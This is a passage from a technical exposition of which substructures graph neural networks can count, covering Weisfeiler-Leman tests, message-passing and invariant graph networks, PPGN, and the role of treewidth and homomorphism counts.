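Pellizzoni and colleagues point out that such indistinguishable pairs are rare in real molecular data, but a single pair is enough to prove that a method cannot count a pattern on all graphs. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not cover disconnected patterns. Lanzinger and Barceló later used treewidth, which explains these limits in general, to show that 1-WL can count induced copies only of patterns with at most two nodes. Their result holds for connected and disconnected patterns, with or without labels.

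### A colour-preserving map for 2-WL

2-WL colours ordered pairs of nodes, so the proof matches pairs of $G_1$ with pairs of $G_2$. Chen and colleagues define a map η that changes only the pairs consisting of a or a′ together with b or b′. In each of these eight ordered pairs, η replaces the second node with its twin in the other copy.

| Pair in $G_1$ | Initial colour | Image under η in $G_2$ | Initial colour |
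|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | edge | (a, b′) | edge |
| (a, b′) | none | (a, b) | none |
| (a′, b′) | edge | (a′, b) | edge |
| (a′, b) | none | (a′, b′) | none |

The reversed pairs, such as (b, a), behave the same way. Each remaining pair has the same initial colour in both graphs, so η preserves initial colours.

To see that later rounds preserve them too, we can put the colour of each pair (i, j) in row i and column j of a square table. 2-WL recolours (i, j) using its old colour, the multiset of colours in row i, and the multiset of colours in column j. Suppose that η has preserved colours up to some round.

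- Rows. The map η changes only second entries, so it sends row i to row i. In row a, for instance, it swaps the entries for b and b′. Row i therefore contains the same multiset of colours in $G_1$ as in $G_2$.
- Columns. Swapping the two copies leaves each graph unchanged, so a pair always has the same colour as the pair of its twins. In $G_1$, (a, b) has the colour that (a, b′) has in $G_2$, which is also the colour of its twin pair (a′, b). Likewise, (a′, b) in $G_1$ has the colour of (a, b) in $G_2$. The other entries of column b do not change, so this column also contains the same colours in both graphs. The same argument works for the other three special columns, and η leaves the remaining ones alone.

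For most pairs this completes the step, because η maps them to themselves. But η maps (a, b) to (a, b′), which lies in column b′. Swapping the copies shows that columns b and b′ of $G_2$ contain the same colours, so (a, b) and its image receive the same new colour. Since η matches every pair in $G_1$ with exactly one pair in $G_2$, the two graphs have equal colour counts after every round.

### Networks that use edge features

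A graph neural network for molecules usually has access to bond types, which might help it tell two graphs apart. But even with such edge features, a message-passing network cannot distinguish two graphs that 2-WL cannot (Chen and colleagues, Theorem 3.2).

The proof follows pairs of nodes through the layers. The claim is that if the pair (i, j) in one graph has the same colour after t rounds as (i′, j′) in the other, then i and i′ have the same state after t layers, as do j and j′. Also, if i and j share an edge, then i′ and j′ share an edge with the same feature.

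At t = 0 the claim holds because the initial colours contain all of this information. Now suppose it holds for t, and let (i, j) and (i′, j′) have the same colour after t + 1 rounds. Then the pairs (i, k), with k running over all nodes of one graph, have the same multiset of old colours as the pairs (i′, k′) in the other. One can therefore match each node k with a node k′ so that the two pairs have equal old colours. By assumption, matched nodes have equal states, and k is a neighbour of i exactly when k′ is a neighbour of i′, along an edge with the same feature. The sums

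$$\sum_{k \in N(i)} M_t\big(h_i^{(t)}, h_k^{(t)}, e_{ik}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{k' \in N(i')} M_t\big(h_{i'}^{(t)}, h_{k'}^{(t)}, e_{i'k'}\big)$$

then have equal terms, so i and i′ receive the same message and the same new state. Replacing the other entry gives the result for j and j′. At the end, the colours of the pairs (i, i) match the nodes of the two graphs one-to-one, with equal states, so the readout returns the same output for both.

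Together with Theorem 3.3, this gives Corollary 3.4, which states that no message-passing network can count induced subgraphs matching any connected pattern with three or more nodes, even with edge features. Chen and colleagues prove the same limit for 2-IGNs.

Edge features also fit into a test that colours single nodes. Barcelo, Galkin and colleagues (2022), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Relational*, record the type of each edge next to the colour of the neighbour it leads to:

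$$c^{(t+1)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c^{(t)}(v),\ \{\!\!\{ (c^{(t)}(u), e_{uv}) : u \in N(v) \}\!\!\}\big).$$

This test is stronger than ordinary 1-WL, which ignores edge types and so cannot distinguish two copies of a graph that differ only in their edge types. Barcelo and colleagues proved that the test is an upper bound on the expressive power of R-GCN and CompGCN, two networks used on knowledge graphs, whose edges stand for relations such as "works for". R-GCN has a separate weight matrix for each edge type, while CompGCN learns a vector for each edge type and combines it with the neighbour's state.

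Both networks can reach the bound if the initial node labels have linearly independent encodings, such as a separate coordinate for each label. CompGCN also needs to combine vectors in a way that can rescale the neighbour's state, such as multiplying them entry by entry. The proof uses a version of R-GCN that sums the messages for each edge type, whereas the original design averages them.

### Counting stars in one layer

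For stars, message-passing networks can perform the subgraph-count. Write $K_{1,s}$ for the star with s leaves. The formula for three-node paths extends to all unlabelled stars with s ≥ 2 leaves, because each of them has one centre v and its leaves are s of the neighbours of v:

$$C_S(G, K_{1,s}) = \sum_{v \in V} \binom{d_v}{s}.$$

For s = 1 the star is a single edge, which the sum counts once from each end, so the total has to be halved.

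The formula needs only degrees because extra edges between the leaves do not affect a subgraph-count. An induced count excludes copies with such edges, and the states of a node's neighbours do not determine which of those neighbours are adjacent.

Theorem 3.5 of Chen and colleagues extends the result to stars with features on their nodes and edges. Each node v contributes nothing unless its feature matches that of the centre. If it does match, v contributes the number of ways to choose neighbours that match the leaves. Let q stand for a combination of an edge feature and a leaf feature. If the pattern has $s_q$ leaves of kind q and v has $d_q(v)$ such neighbours, the contribution is

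$$\prod_q \binom{d_q(v)}{s_q}.$$

Methane is a carbon atom with single bonds to four hydrogens. Formaldehyde is a carbon with single bonds to two hydrogens and a double bond to an oxygen.

| Star with a carbon at the centre | Methane | Formaldehyde |
|---|---|---|
| Two hydrogens, single bonds | $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ | $\binom{2}{2} = 1$ |
| One hydrogen, single bond; one oxygen, double bond | 0 | $\binom{2}{1}\binom{1}{1} = 2$ |

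A network can compute these contributions in one layer. The message from a neighbour of kind q is a list with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere, so the messages at v sum to the list of the numbers $d_q(v)$. The update function computes v's contribution from this list and v's feature, and the readout adds up the contributions of all nodes. For the general case, Chen and colleagues rely on a result of Xu and colleagues that sums of suitably encoded neighbour states can represent any function of a node and its multiset of neighbours if the possible features form a countable set.

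A network that averages neighbours' features instead of summing them cannot even count edges in unlabelled graphs. For example, it gives the same output for a four-cycle, which has four edges, and a complete graph on four nodes, which has six.

2-WL can distinguish every pair of graphs that a message-passing network can, so it can also count stars. Chen and colleagues state this as Corollary 3.6.

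### The complete list without labels

Two years before Chen and colleagues, Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018), in *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*, had determined exactly which unlabelled patterns have the same subgraph-count in all pairs of graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish. The list consists of

- the stars $K_{1,s}$ for every s ≥ 1, which include the single edge and the three-node path;
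- the pair of disjoint edges, $2K_2$;
- any of these patterns with isolated nodes added.

The formula for two disjoint edges follows from the one for stars. Any two edges either share a node, in which case they form a three-node path, or are disjoint. If G has e edges, then

$$C_S(G, 2K_2) = \binom{e}{2} - \sum_{v \in V} \binom{d_v}{2}.$$

The formula gives 15 − 6 = 9 for both the two triangles and the six-cycle. A network that only sums one number per node cannot compute this count for all graphs, because the count grows with the square of e. The readout has to compute e first and then apply the formula.

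If a pattern F has p nodes, none of them isolated, then adding r isolated nodes to F multiplies its subgraph-count in an n-node graph by $\binom{n-p}{r}$, because any r of the n − p nodes outside a copy of F can serve as the isolated ones. For example, an edge with one isolated node occurs 6 × 4 = 24 times in both the six-cycle and the two triangles, although its induced count is 12 in the six-cycle and 18 in the two triangles. The subgraph-count of a pattern with no edges depends only on n.

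All the counts on the list depend only on node degrees, which 1-WL computes in its first round. Later rounds distinguish more graphs, including some with different triangle counts, such as a triangle with a two-node tail and a square with one extra node attached. But they don't make any other unlabelled pattern countable.

### Why other patterns fail

Arvind and colleagues exclude all other patterns by constructing pairs of indistinguishable graphs with different pattern counts. They do this separately for patterns with a cycle, patterns that contain a four-node path, and the remaining collections of disjoint stars.

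For a pattern with a cycle, the argument uses two graphs in which all nodes have the same degree. The first consists of complete graphs just large enough to contain the pattern, and the second has no cycle as short as the one in the pattern. For the four-cycle, the first can be ten complete graphs on four nodes, and the second can be four copies of the Petersen graph, which has ten nodes of degree 3 and no cycle shorter than five. Both graphs then have 40 nodes of degree 3, but the first contains 30 four-cycles and the second contains none.

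If a pattern has no cycles, each of its connected parts is a tree, and any tree that is not a star contains a four-node path. The number of four-node paths is

$$C_S(G, P_4) = \sum_{uv \in E} (d_u - 1)(d_v - 1) - 3 \times \text{triangles},$$

where $P_4$ is the four-node path. The sum runs over the possible middle edges. For each middle edge u–v, it multiplies the number of other neighbours of u by the number of other neighbours of v. But if both choices are the same node, the result is a triangle instead of a path, and this happens once for each edge of a triangle. The sum is 6 for both the two triangles and the six-cycle. Subtracting the correction gives 6 − 6 = 0 paths in the triangles and 6 − 0 = 6 in the six-cycle. A message-passing network can compute the sum in two layers but not the correction.

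The proof for larger trees uses the same idea. Let $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, \ldots$ be the nodes of a longest path in the tree, in order. Merging $v_1$ with $v_4$ creates a triangle on $v_2$, $v_3$ and $v_4$. The first graph consists of two copies of this merged graph. The second is the same, except that the edge $v_2$–$v_4$ in each copy is replaced by an edge from $v_2$ to the other copy's $v_4$. The second graph contains the original tree, because the other copy's $v_4$ can take the place of $v_1$, but the first does not, because each copy has fewer nodes than the tree. For the four-node path, the two graphs are again the two triangles and the six-cycle.

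This leaves collections of disjoint stars. Three disjoint edges occur twice in the six-cycle and never in the two triangles, since a triangle has no two disjoint edges. A star with three leaves plus a separate edge occurs six times in the prism and never in the complete bipartite graph $K_{3,3}$, although both graphs have six nodes of degree 3. The prism is two triangles with an edge between each pair of corresponding corners, and $K_{3,3}$ connects each of three nodes to each of three others. In both graphs, a star with three leaves consists of a node and all its neighbours, so two nodes remain. In the prism these two are adjacent for each of the six possible centres. In $K_{3,3}$ they are on the same side as the centre, so they are never adjacent.

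Arvind and colleagues extend a few such examples to all larger collections of stars. Adding the same separate star to both graphs in a pair gives a pair for a collection with one more star. Attaching a new node to every existing node gives a pair for a collection whose stars each have one more leaf.

Some patterns are easier to detect than to count. Arvind and colleagues found that 1-WL can detect three patterns outside the list, meaning that for each pattern, any two graphs 1-WL cannot distinguish either both contain it or both lack it.

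| Pattern | Subgraph-count in two triangles | Subgraph-count in six-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Three-node path and a separate edge | 18 | 12 |
| Two separate three-node paths | 9 | 3 |
| Three-node path and two separate edges | 0 | 0 |

The last pattern has seven nodes, too many to fit in either graph, but Arvind and colleagues give another pair in which its counts differ. 1-WL can detect these patterns because a graph that lacks one of them has such a restricted form that 1-WL can nearly always distinguish it from every other graph. The only exceptions occur with the seven-node pattern, where 1-WL cannot distinguish the two triangles from the six-cycle, but neither graph contains that pattern.

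### How labels change the list

With labels, message-passing networks can count some trees that are not stars. Consider a path whose nodes are red, white, white and blue, in that order. For a white node u, let r(u) be the number of its red neighbours and b(u) the number of its blue ones. The number of such paths is

$$\sum_{u \text{ white}} r(u) \sum_{\substack{v \in N(u) \\ v \text{ white}}} b(v).$$

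Counting paths that run red, white, white, blue needs no correction for triangles, because the two ends are always different nodes. The network's first layer computes r and b, the numbers of red and blue neighbours of each node. In the second layer, each white node sums b over its white neighbours and multiplies the total by its own r. If both ends of the path are red, they can be the same node, so the count must be corrected for triangles.

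Pellizzoni and colleagues give a general condition on a tree's labels under which message-passing networks can count the tree. The condition holds if the tree can be rooted so that no node has the same label as one of its grandchildren, and if no two nodes three or more steps apart share a label. Every star, including those in Theorem 3.5, meets this condition when rooted at its centre, because it has no grandchildren and its leaves are only two steps apart. If two nodes three or more steps apart do share a label, message-passing networks cannot count the tree on all graphs.

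1-WL cannot count triangles even in graphs with node labels. For example, one graph consists of two separate triangles, each with a red, a white and a blue node, and another is a six-cycle coloured red, white, blue, red, white, blue. In both graphs, every node has one neighbour of each of the other two colours. 1-WL therefore never splits the three initial colours and cannot distinguish the graphs, although the first has two triangles and the second has none.

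## What invariant graph networks can count

A message-passing network keeps one state per node, while an invariant graph network of order 2, or 2-IGN, keeps a list of numbers for every ordered pair of nodes, whether or not they share an edge. A 2-IGN distinguishes exactly the same graphs as 2-WL, so it has the same limits as message passing and cannot count triangles either. Adding matrix multiplication raises its power to that of 3-WL without enlarging the arrays.

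### The graph as an array

Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks*, represent a graph with n nodes as an n×n array with several numbers, or channels, in each entry. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, entry (i, i) holds the features of node i, entry (i, j) holds the features of the edge between i and j, and one extra channel holds the adjacency matrix A. If the graph has no features, only A remains. The network starts from this array, $B_0$, and computes a new array in each of T steps:

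$$B_t = \sigma\big(L_t(B_{t-1})\big), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

Each $L_t$ is a linear layer that turns one array into another, and σ applies a non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, to each number separately. A final linear layer h reduces $B_T$ to a short list of numbers that does not depend on how the nodes are numbered, and an ordinary neural network turns this list into the prediction.

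The layers $L_t$ must be equivariant, meaning that renumbering the nodes reorders the rows and columns of the output in the same way as those of the input.

### Where the 15 operations come from

With one channel, a linear layer computes

$$L(B)_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} T_{ijkl}\, B_{kl} + Y_{ij}.$$

Without restrictions, T would have $n^4$ coefficients, or 625 for a graph with five nodes. Equivariance forces most of them to be equal, because a coefficient can depend only on which of its four indices coincide. For example, $T_{1213}$ must equal $T_{4245}$, since some renumbering of the nodes turns (1, 2, 1, 3) into (4, 2, 4, 5). In both cases the first and third indices coincide and the others differ.

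| Which indices coincide | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| All four | 1 |
| Three, with the fourth different | 4 |
| Two separate pairs | 3 |
| One pair, with the other two different | 6 |
| None | 1 |
| Total | 15 |

A layer therefore has 15 free coefficients for any graph with at least four nodes. The constant Y adds two more, one for the diagonal and one for all other entries. With d input channels and d′ output channels, the total is 15dd′ + 2d′. The final layer h has two coefficients per pair of channels, because it can only combine the sum of the diagonal with the sum of the other entries.

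For a faster implementation, Maron and colleagues replace the 15 coincidence patterns with 15 familiar operations that generate the same layers.

| Operation | Versions | Result for an adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the array | 1 | A |
| Transpose it (swap rows and columns) | 1 | A again, since edges have no direction |
| Keep the diagonal and set the rest to zero | 1 | zeros |
| Sum each row and write the result along rows, along columns or on the diagonal | 3 | node degrees |
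| Sum each column and do the same | 3 | node degrees again |
| Sum the whole array and write the result everywhere or on the diagonal | 2 | twice the number of edges |
| Sum the diagonal and do the same | 2 | zeros |
| Copy the diagonal entries along rows or along columns | 2 | zeros |

Only six of these operations give different, non-zero results for an adjacency matrix. The output of the first layer need not be symmetric or have a zero diagonal, so later layers can use all 15.

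To count three-node paths, a 2-IGN first sums the rows of A and writes each degree $d_i$ on the diagonal. Layers that only copy entries and mix their channels then act as an ordinary neural network on each entry, which can turn $d_i$ into $d_i(d_i-1)/2$. The final layer adds up the diagonal.

A 2-IGN can also imitate any message-passing layer as closely as desired:

1. Store the node states on the diagonal and copy them along rows and columns. Entry (i, j) then contains the states of both i and j, as well as $A_{ij}$ and the edge features.
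2. Apply a neural network to each entry to compute the message from j to i, and set it to zero where $A_{ij} = 0$.
3. Sum each row and write the total message on the diagonal.
4. Apply another neural network to the diagonal entries to obtain the new states.

Because the number of weights does not depend on n, a trained 2-IGN accepts graphs of any size, but it may be less accurate on sizes it was not trained on. Maron and colleagues trained networks on 40×40 arrays to keep the diagonal and erase the rest. The mean squared error was 0.000015 on new arrays of that size, but 0.015 on 30×30 and 0.0055 on 50×50 arrays. Networks trained to sum the diagonal also did poorly at other sizes.

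### Why a 2-IGN is no stronger than 2-WL

Chen and colleagues prove in Lemma 4.2 that 2-IGNs cannot distinguish more graphs than 2-WL, even though a 2-IGN layer uses all $n^2$ entries. In one round, 2-WL recolours the pair (i, j) using only its old colour and the colours in row i and column j.

Take two graphs that 2-WL cannot distinguish. The claim is that if the pair (i, j) in one graph has the same colour after t rounds as (i′, j′) in the other, then the network's entries for these pairs are equal after t layers. This holds at t = 0 because the initial colours contain everything in the input arrays. Now suppose it holds for t, and let (i, j) and (i′, j′) have the same colour after t + 1 rounds.

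If i and j are different nodes, the $n^2$ pairs of nodes fall into ten classes according to how they overlap with i and j. The layer uses one coefficient per class, so its output at (i, j) depends only on the sum of the entries in each class. In the table, k and l are any two different nodes other than i and j. The last column gives the sums of the adjacency entries when i and j are neighbours in the six-cycle or in the two triangles.

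| Class | Why the new colour of (i, j) fixes the old colours in the class | Sum in either graph |
|---|---|---|
| (i, j) | The update includes the old colour | 1 |
| (j, i) | The colour of a pair fixes that of the reversed pair | 1 |
| (i, i) | It is the only diagonal pair in row i | 0 |
| (i, k) | These pairs are the rest of row i | 1 |
| (j, j) | It is the only diagonal pair in column j | 0 |
| (k, j) | These pairs are the rest of column j | 1 |
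| (k, i) | These pairs are the reverse of (i, k) | 1 |
| (j, k) | These pairs are the reverse of (k, j) | 1 |
| (k, k) | These are all diagonal pairs except (i, i) and (j, j) | 0 |
| (k, l) | These are all the remaining pairs | 6 |

In 2-WL, a diagonal pair never has the same colour as an off-diagonal one, so one can identify the colour of (i, i) among those in row i. Since 2-WL does not distinguish the two graphs, their full arrays contain the same colours. Removing the colours of the first eight classes therefore leaves the same colours in both graphs for the last two classes.

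Chen and colleagues list only nine classes because they leave out (j, i). The gap is easy to fill because a pair's initial colour determines that of the reversed pair. Every round preserves this property, since reversing all pairs turns row i into column i.

Each class thus contains the same multiset of old colours in both graphs. By assumption, equal colours mean equal entries, so the class sums agree and the layer gives the same output at (i, j) and (i′, j′), both before and after applying σ. If i = j, there are five classes, and a similar argument applies. Together, the ten classes and these five correspond to the 15 coincidence patterns. After the last layer, the two arrays have the same diagonal sum and the same off-diagonal sum, so the network gives the same prediction for both graphs.

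Like 2-WL, a layer cannot detect whether i and j share a neighbour, because it sums the entries (i, k) separately from the entries (k, j).

### Equality with 2-WL

In *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, Maron and colleagues prove the bound in the other direction by constructing, for every k ≥ 2, a k-IGN that carries out k-WL, one layer per round. For k = 2, the network has to store the multiset of colours in each row and column. It does this by computing powers of each entry and summing them along rows and columns, since the sums of sufficiently many powers determine a multiset of numbers. A plain sum is not enough, because {{1, 3}} and {{2, 2}} both add up to 4, while their sums of squares are 10 and 8. If each colour consists of several numbers, the network also needs products of their powers.

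This encoding can require very wide layers. When each colour consists of $a$ numbers, the construction uses $\binom{n+a}{a}$ channels, which is 176,851 for $a = 3$ and $n = 100$. The construction proves that suitable networks exist, but it is not a practical way to build them.

Together, the two bounds show that 2-IGNs are exactly as powerful as 2-WL. They can therefore count every star as a subgraph, but they cannot count any connected pattern with three or more nodes as an induced subgraph. Arvind and colleagues' full list of unlabelled patterns for 1-WL also applies to 2-IGNs. Storing all $n^2$ node pairs thus adds no counting power over a message-passing network.

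### Arrays with more dimensions

A k-IGN stores an entry for every k-tuple of nodes. Each layer has one coefficient for each way that 2k indices can coincide, with k indices for the input entry and k for the output entry. The number of coefficients is a Bell number, which counts the ways to divide a set into groups. It is 15 for k = 2, 203 for k = 3 and 4,140 for k = 4. For 32 input and 32 output channels, the parameter formula in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives 15,424 weights for a 2-IGN layer and 208,032 for a 3-IGN layer, including bias terms.

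Since k-IGNs are at least as powerful as k-WL, they can compute both the subgraph-count and the induced-subgraph-count of every pattern with at most k nodes. For example, a 3-IGN can fill an array with a 1 at (u, v, w) if v is adjacent to both u and w, and u and w are distinct, and a 0 otherwise. Each three-node path appears twice, once in each direction, so the subgraph-count is half the sum of the array. Leaving out the triples in which u and w are adjacent gives the induced-subgraph-count. For a triangle with an extra node attached, the sums are 10 and 4, so the graph contains five paths, two of them induced.

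Whether a k-IGN could distinguish more graphs than k-WL was still open in 2019. Chen and colleagues proved that it cannot when k = 2 and the graphs are undirected. Geerts (2020), in *The expressive power of kth-order invariant graph networks*, proved the same for every k ≥ 2 and for directed graphs as well, so k-IGNs and k-WL are equally powerful.

Checking classes one by one is not practical for general k, so Geerts uses a result of Cai, Fürer and Immerman about logical formulas with at most k variables, built from statements such as "there are at least three nodes x adjacent to y". If two k-tuples have the same colour after t rounds of k-WL, they satisfy the same formulas with up to t nested "there are at least" statements. If the old colours in some class differed between the two graphs, then for most classes Geerts can express this difference as a formula with k − 1 additional levels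 of nesting. The tuples would then have received different colours within k − 1 further rounds, contradicting the assumption that their colours are equal. For the remaining classes, he uses the fact that k-WL does not distinguish the graphs as a whole.

This proof matches one layer of a k-IGN with k − 1 rounds of k-WL. For k = 3, a layer can pass information directly from $(v_1, w_2, w_3)$ to $(v_1, v_2, v_3)$. 3-WL replaces only one node per round, so it needs two rounds and goes through $(v_1, v_2, w_3)$. A k-IGN may therefore need fewer layers than k-WL needs rounds, but it cannot distinguish any graphs that k-WL cannot.

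Azizian and Lelarge (2020), in *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, turned the equality into a result about approximation. On graphs whose features lie in a closed and bounded range, k-IGNs can approximate every continuous invariant function that takes equal values on any two graphs k-WL cannot distinguish. This result covers infinitely many graphs, whereas Chen and colleagues' proof that distinguishing graphs amounts to counting substructures requires a finite set. Azizian and Lelarge allow any number of channels and do not establish how fast that number must grow with n.

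### Adding matrix multiplication

To reach 3-WL without storing triples, Maron and colleagues designed the provably powerful graph network, or PPGN. It works on n×n arrays and consists of blocks in place of the 15-operation layers. Each block applies three small neural networks, $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, to every entry of its input X. It then multiplies the results of $m_1$ and $m_2$ as matrices, separately for each channel:

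$$W_{ij} = \sum_{w} m_1(X)_{iw}\; m_2(X)_{wj}.$$

The block outputs W and $m_3(X)$ side by side. After the last block, the PPGN sums the diagonal and the off-diagonal entries, as a 2-IGN does.

The product pairs the entry (i, w) with the entry (w, j) for the same node w, which 2-FWL does but 2-WL does not. Suppose two nodes w give the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) in one graph but (1, 4) and (3, 2) in another. Collecting the first and second entries separately gives {{1, 3}} and {{2, 4}} for both graphs, but the sums of products differ, with 1·2 + 3·4 = 14 for the first and 1·4 + 3·2 = 10 for the second. With enough products of powers, a block can encode the whole multiset of pairs and so carry out one round of 2-FWL.

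For triangles, it is enough to multiply A by itself. Entry (i, j) of $A^2$ is the number of common neighbours of i and j, and entry (i, i) is the degree of i. If nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and node 4 is attached to node 3, then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&0\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 1&1&0&1\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&1&1\\ 1&2&1&1\\ 1&1&3&0\\ 1&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry keeps the values of $A^2$ only where i and j are adjacent. A common neighbour of two adjacent nodes completes a triangle, and each triangle contains six ordered pairs of adjacent nodes. Hence

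$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(A^2)_{ij} = 6 \times \text{triangles}.$$

The sum is 6 in the example, so there is one triangle. It is 12 for the two separate triangles and 0 for the six-cycle. A PPGN computes $A^2$ in its first block, and $m_3$ in the second block can multiply $A^2$ by $A$ entry by entry.

The same matrices give other counts. The number of triangles that contain node i is half the sum of row i of the entrywise product. In the example, this is 1 for nodes 1, 2 and 3 and 0 for node 4. The number of induced three-node paths is half the sum of the entries of $A^2$ for pairs of different, non-adjacent nodes. In the example, four such entries equal 1, so there are two paths.

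Matrix multiplication alone would not take a network beyond 1-WL. The entries of $A^2$ add up to the sum of the squared degrees, which 1-WL already determines. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) identifies entrywise multiplication and the trace (the sum of the diagonal) as the operations that take a network beyond 1-WL once it has explicit powers of $A$. A 2-IGN can approximate entrywise products and compute traces, but it cannot form $A^2$.

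Azizian and Lelarge proved that PPGNs are also no stronger than 3-WL, so the two can count exactly the same patterns. More generally, a version that works on k-tuples and multiplies k arrays instead of two has the power of (k+1)-WL. Geerts notes that using several matrix products in one layer does not make the pair version more powerful, although it may reduce the number of layers needed.

### Memory and time

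| Network | Equally powerful test | Memory per channel | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 1-WL and 2-WL | nodes + edges | nodes + edges |
| 2-IGN | 1-WL and 2-WL | $n^2$ | $n^2$ |
| PPGN | 3-WL | $n^2$ | $n^3$ |
| 3-IGN | 3-WL | $n^3$ | at least $n^3$ |

Compared with a 3-IGN, a PPGN mainly saves memory, since multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way still takes $n^3$ multiplications. Maron and colleagues compare the PPGN with the earlier network from *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* that works on sets of three nodes. That network needs memory of order $n^3$ and time of order $n^4$, though they think the time could probably be reduced to order $n^3$.

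They also tested whether a PPGN benefits from the 15 linear operations. On NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds, networks with matrix products generalised better than a network with only the linear operations. Using both gave about the same accuracy as matrix products alone but required more computation.

Message passing remains much faster on graphs with few edges, such as molecules. In timings that Chen and colleagues reproduce from an earlier benchmark, one pass through the molecules of the ZINC dataset took 335 seconds for a PPGN and 2.3 seconds for GIN, a message-passing network. Counting triangles doesn't require some of the extra work, since it uses only the entries of $A^2$ for pairs of adjacent nodes. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* saves work in a similar way, multiplying powers of $A$ entrywise by a mask that is zero for most pairs, which keeps the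 matrices in the network's layers sparse.

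## Why treewidth decides which patterns can be counted

1-WL can count stars but not triangles or four-node paths. The explanation uses a third kind of count, the number of homomorphisms from a pattern into a graph. k-FWL determines this number in all graphs exactly when the pattern has treewidth at most k. Subgraph counts and induced-subgraph counts are weighted sums of homomorphism counts, so treewidth also determines which of them k-FWL can compute.

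### Homomorphism counts

A homomorphism from a pattern F to a graph G maps each node of F to a node of G so that every edge of F maps to an edge of G. It may map several nodes of F to the same node of G, but never two adjacent ones, because no node of G has an edge to itself. If the graphs have labels, it must preserve them. We write hom(F, G) for the number of homomorphisms from F to G.

| Pattern F | hom(F, G) | Two triangles | Six-cycle |
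|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 2 × edges | 12 | 12 |
| Three-node path | $\sum_v d_v^2$ | 24 | 24 |
| Four-node path | $2\sum_{uv \in E} d_u d_v$ | 48 | 48 |
| Triangle | 6 × triangles | 12 | 0 |

A homomorphism from the three-node path maps the middle node to some node $v$ and each end to any of the $d_v$ neighbours of $v$, which gives $d_v^2$ homomorphisms for each $v$. Both ends can map to the same neighbour, so a homomorphism from a path is a walk, which can revisit nodes.

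Lovász proved in 1967 that two graphs are isomorphic exactly when every pattern has equally many homomorphisms into both. Counting homomorphisms from only some patterns gives a weaker comparison, and the Weisfeiler-Leman tests correspond to counting only from patterns of limited treewidth.

### Treewidth

A tree decomposition of F is a tree in which each node carries a set of nodes of F, its bag. It has to meet three conditions:

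- every node of F lies in at least one bag;
- the two ends of every edge of F lie together in at least one bag;
- the bags that contain any given node of F form a connected part of the tree.

The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus 1. The treewidth of F is the smallest width among its decompositions.

For a six-cycle with nodes 1 to 6, four bags in a row are enough:

$$\{1,2,3\} - \{1,3,4\} - \{1,4,5\} - \{1,5,6\}.$$

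The first bag contains the edges 1–2 and 2–3, the second contains 3–4, the third contains 4–5, and the last contains 5–6 and 6–1. Node 1 lies in every bag, and each other node lies in one bag or in two neighbouring ones. The largest bag has three nodes, so the width is 2. No decomposition of a cycle has width 1, because the connected graphs of treewidth 1 are exactly the trees with at least one edge. In a complete graph on m nodes, some bag must contain every node, so the treewidth is m − 1.

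Treewidth also measures how much an algorithm has to store when it counts homomorphisms piece by piece. To count walks, it stores only the number of walks that end at each node, then extends them all by one step. To count cycles, it must also store where each walk began. *Homomorphisms Are a Good Basis for Counting Small Subgraphs* (Curticapean, Dell and Marx, 2017) describes a general algorithm of this kind. For a fixed pattern of treewidth t and a graph with n nodes, it takes time of order $n^{t+1}$.

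### Trees and 1-WL

Dvořák (2010) and Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018), in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*, independently proved that k-FWL distinguishes two graphs exactly when some pattern of treewidth at most k has different numbers of homomorphisms into them. For k = 1, this means that 1-WL distinguishes two graphs exactly when some tree has different numbers of homomorphisms into them.

One direction follows from a recursion. Root a tree T at one of its nodes, and let $h_T(v)$ be the number of homomorphisms that send the root to v. If the subtrees below the root's children are $T_1, \dots, T_r$, then

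$$h_T(v) = \prod_{i=1}^{r} \ \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_{T_i}(u),$$

and a tree with a single node has $h_T(v) = 1$. Each level of the tree uses only values at the neighbours, so the colour of v after t rounds determines $h_T(v)$ for every tree of depth at most t. If every colour occurs equally often in two graphs, the sum of $h_T(v)$ over all nodes is the same in both. For example, rooting the four-node path at its second node gives $h_T(v) = d_v \sum_{u \in N(v)} d_u$, which depends only on the colour of v after two rounds.

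For the other direction, every pair of graphs that 1-WL distinguishes must have a tree whose homomorphism counts differ between them. Kozachinskiy (2025), in *Dvořák–Dell–Grohe–Rattan theorem via an asymptotic argument*, gives a short construction. Suppose the two graphs have different degree sequences. A star with n leaves has $d_v^n$ homomorphisms that send its centre to v, where $d_v$ is the degree of v. When n is large, the largest degree that occurs more often in one graph than in the other outweighs all smaller degrees, so some star has different counts in the two graphs.

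If the colours differ only after the second round, the proof joins the centre of a star with m leaves to a new root. This branch assigns $\sum_{u \in N(v)} d_u^m$ to each node v, and for large m, nodes with different colours get different numbers. Joining n copies of the branch at the root raises every number to the power n. For large n, the largest number that occurs more often in one graph again dominates the difference between the two graphs' counts. Repeating the construction covers later rounds, and nodes without neighbours need only a small extra argument.

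For example, the triangle with a two-node tail and the square with one node attached have the same degrees, so no star distinguishes them. With m = 1, the branch is a path with two edges, and the number for v is the sum of its neighbours' degrees. These sums are 5, 5, 6, 4 and 2 in the first graph and 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3 in the second. Both lists add up to 22. Joining two branches gives a five-node path, which distinguishes the graphs because the squares of the sums add up to 106 in the first and 100 in the second.

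A path is enough in this example, but Dell and colleagues give two graphs that 1-WL distinguishes even though every path has the same number of homomorphisms into both. Any tree whose homomorphism counts distinguish these graphs must branch.

### Tuples and bags

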